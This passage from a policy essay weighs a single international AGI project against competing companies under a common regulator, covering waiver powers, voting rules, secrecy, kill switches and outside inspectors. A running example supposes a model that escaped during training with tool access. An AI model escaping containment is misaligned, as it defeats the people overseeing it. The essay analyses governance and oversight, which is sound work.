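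Still, the two cases suggest that a consolidated project should pay more attention to who can waive a rule than to how quickly it can write one. Suppose that in the earlier example the director wants to skip a test on 20 March because member governments are waiting for the model. If the director can waive the test alone, the amendment of 9 March offers little protection. If the heads of evaluation and security must also sign, and the project reports every waiver to the members the same day, it is much more likely to follow the rule the first time doing so is inconvenient.

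### The years needed to found a joint project

The most practical objection is that the project would come too late. The French physicist Louis de Broglie proposed a European research laboratory in December 1949. Chatham House describes how Niels Bohr and other leading scientists lobbied governments for one. CERN came into being in September 1954, nearly five years after de Broglie's proposal. ITER, the international fusion reactor in France, took far longer. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed joint fusion research at their summit in November 1985. The members signed the ITER agreement in November 2006, it took effect in October 2007, and the reactor is still under construction.

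*The European Commission is playing with words*, a commentary in Science|Business, argues that Europe has not begun on a CERN for AI either, since none of the Commission's initiatives deserves the name. The Centre for Future Generations estimates that its version would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years.

Supporters can answer with the history of Intelsat. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Congress committed the United States to a global satellite system in August 1962, before consulting other countries. The first members signed in August 1964, and the organisation launched a satellite in April 1965. The United States hurried because it wanted a victory in the space race. It negotiated with a small group of allies, and the Europeans bargained as a bloc. The 1964 agreements were also temporary, which let the members postpone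 their hardest disagreements. The permanent agreements took four years, from February 1969 to February 1973.

An AI project could save further time by hiring companies that already have staff and data centres, whereas CERN and ITER had to build their machines first. But Forethought lists reasons to expect slower negotiations. The United States relies on Taiwan for chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them, so its allies could hold out for better terms than they got in 1964. AGI would also matter far more to armed forces than communications satellites did, so governments would be less willing to share it.

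Even two years is a long time at the recent pace of AI progress. In that time, METR's time horizon would grow 64-fold if it doubled every four months, or about 11-fold if it doubled every seven. Laws and company policies would have to deal with the models developed over those two years.

Forethought has proposed a way to start sooner. When AI crosses defined capability thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month would probably be enough to agree on an outline, but the much simpler Intelsat agreement took two years, even with a willing American government. The outcome would then depend on whether the pause continued after the month.

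### Changes that need the members' consent

Once the project exists, its member states may slow changes to its safety policy. Under MacAskill's two-thirds rule, the United States, with 52% of the vote, would need almost another 15 percentage points to pass a change. The other eight founders hold exactly 15% between them, so until later members had bought voting shares, nearly any founder could block an amendment that all the others wanted. The United States could also block any amendment, since none could reach two-thirds without its votes.

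Important decisions at Intelsat initially needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some of them, including budgets and launches, the additional share fell to 8.5% if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Forethought notes that in practice members made most decisions unanimously. A similar fallback would limit delays in an AI project to about two months, but it would make it easier to pass a weaker rule by waiting.

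A better arrangement would make the policy easier to tighten than to loosen. The director, or even the head of safety, could halt a run or tighten a limit at once. Any loosening would need a supermajority of the members, so delays in getting their consent would protect the policy. But many revisions do both. A new test may catch some dangers the old one missed and miss others it caught, and the companies' version histories contain several such mixed changes. The project would need someone other than the director to classify each amendment, with doubtful cases counting as loosening.

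This arrangement assumes that an overly strict rule does little harm while the members deliberate. That is usually true when the rule delays training. It could be false if the rule blocked a defensive use of AI that members urgently needed, or gave a country outside the project time to catch up.

### One policy for everyone

If a single project misjudges a danger, no other developer is working under a better policy. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety. They suggest that MAGIC could be a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would make it somewhat less secure.

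The reply is that for a catastrophe, the most careless developer matters more than the average one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of five companies has a 2% chance per year of making a catastrophic mistake, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of them makes it is

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 9.6%

A single project would then be safer if its yearly chance stayed below 9.6%, so it could be more than four times as error-prone as each company and still reduce the total risk.

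Assuming that the companies' risks are independent overstates the benefit of merging them. Real companies use similar methods, hire from the same pool of people and rely on some of the same evaluators. If all five had the same blind spot, the total risk would be much closer to 2% than to 9.6%, and merging them would barely reduce it. Companies can also catch each other's mistakes, which lowers each company's risk below 2%. The calculation also treats all catastrophes as equal, although a mistake by a project with most of the world's advanced chips could do more damage than the same mistake by one of five companies.

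### A policy that outsiders cannot see

MAGIC's scientists would work in separate compartments, under agreements that make disclosure punishable by prison, and could not join a similar project afterwards. These restrictions would make theft less likely, but they would also make it dangerous for a scientist to report that the director is ignoring the policy. Today a dissatisfied researcher can move to another company, and competitors have the skill and the motive to expose malpractice. Forethought doubts that formal checks could fully replace competitors. A monopoly could also break a promise of openness and stay in business, because its customers would have no rival to move to.

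The Centre for Future Generations proposes nearly the opposite approach from MAGIC. It wants whistleblower protection, public safety assessments and disclosure of what the institution's models can do, including models still in training. Under its proposal, a research programme could be ended for hiding information without a clear security reason. It also warns that public institutions often account for small expenses in detail while leaving their largest strategic decisions unexplained. An institution that works on trustworthy AI alongside more advanced competitors can promise this openness more easily. If it led the world and its models could design weapons, the security exceptions would probably grow until they covered most of what outsiders wanted to know.

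MacAskill would give the members physical control through kill switches in the data centres, which the leadership of every founding country could use. If the technology allows it, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. These measures mainly protect the allies against an American takeover. They would also let members enforce the safety policy, but only if they knew about a violation; Moore had the authority to stop the Challenger launch but lacked the information.

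Each member could therefore place its own inspectors in the project, with access to test results and the list of waivers. Nine governments are less likely than one to overlook or hide a violation, unless they all want the model finished. The public would still have to trust the inspectors.

### A project with an outside regulator

Several designs try to keep the speed of an internal policy while restoring some of the lost protection. One has a separate public body oversee the project. The US National Transportation Safety Board is a precedent for making such a body independent. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #61* recounts that Congress moved the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1975 because it had concluded that an agency could investigate accidents properly only if it was totally separate from all others.

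The Board investigates and makes recommendations but cannot enforce them. A regulator for the AI project would need more power. It could receive every policy change and waiver on the day the director signs it, and the project could not loosen a requirement until the regulator agreed. Tightening a requirement would still take eight days in the earlier example, because it would need no outside approval.

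Such a regulator would have no similar project for comparison, whereas a body that supervises five companies can ask why one of them cannot do what the other four do. The regulator would therefore have to take the director's word for what is feasible or maintain a strong research staff of its own, and most of the qualified people would already work for the project. If the project were international, the founding treaty would also have to give the regulator its rights of access and its power to refuse, because treaty organisations such as CERN normally have immunity from national courts.

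Forethought mentions another way to limit the project's power, which is to restrict it to safety testing and pre-training, the large initial training run. The project would have to share models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. The project alone would then decide whether to build a more capable base model, while customers could still choose between suppliers. However, a growing share of new capability comes from work done after pre-training. A company that gave a shared model better tools could create a danger that the project had not tested for, and public rules for those companies would lag as they do now.

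### Competing companies under a common body

The alternative is to leave the companies separate and have a central body make the urgent decisions. Forethought suggests that developers could need this body's approval before they train significantly more capable AI. The body could also issue urgent requirements to all developers, much as the FAA issues airworthiness directives.

In the earlier example, the company whose model escaped on 2 March would have to tell the body the next day. The body's staff would repeat the test, and on 9 March they would order every frontier developer to remove tool access during training unless its model passed the same test. The order could expire after 90 days unless the body confirmed it after a hearing. Companies that disagreed could go to court but would have to comply in the meantime. The body could show the details of the escape to the judge while keeping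 them secret from the public.

In theory, this takes no longer than the internal update and covers just as many models. But it depends on the first company reporting a discovery that will stop its own work, so the body would need inspectors inside each developer and penalties for failing to report. The body would also have to judge quickly whether a finding about one company's model applied to the other companies' models, and it would know those designs less well than the project's director knows a single model.

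Companies would still compete, but the need for approval would limit how far one could pull ahead by taking risks. This limit depends on a workable test for "significantly more capable", which would have the same weaknesses as other compute and capability thresholds.

A national body could start sooner than an international project because it needs a statute rather than a treaty, but its orders would bind only developers within that country's jurisdiction. If an American body stopped five companies on 9 March, a Chinese developer could continue, and the five companies would raise this objection at the hearing.
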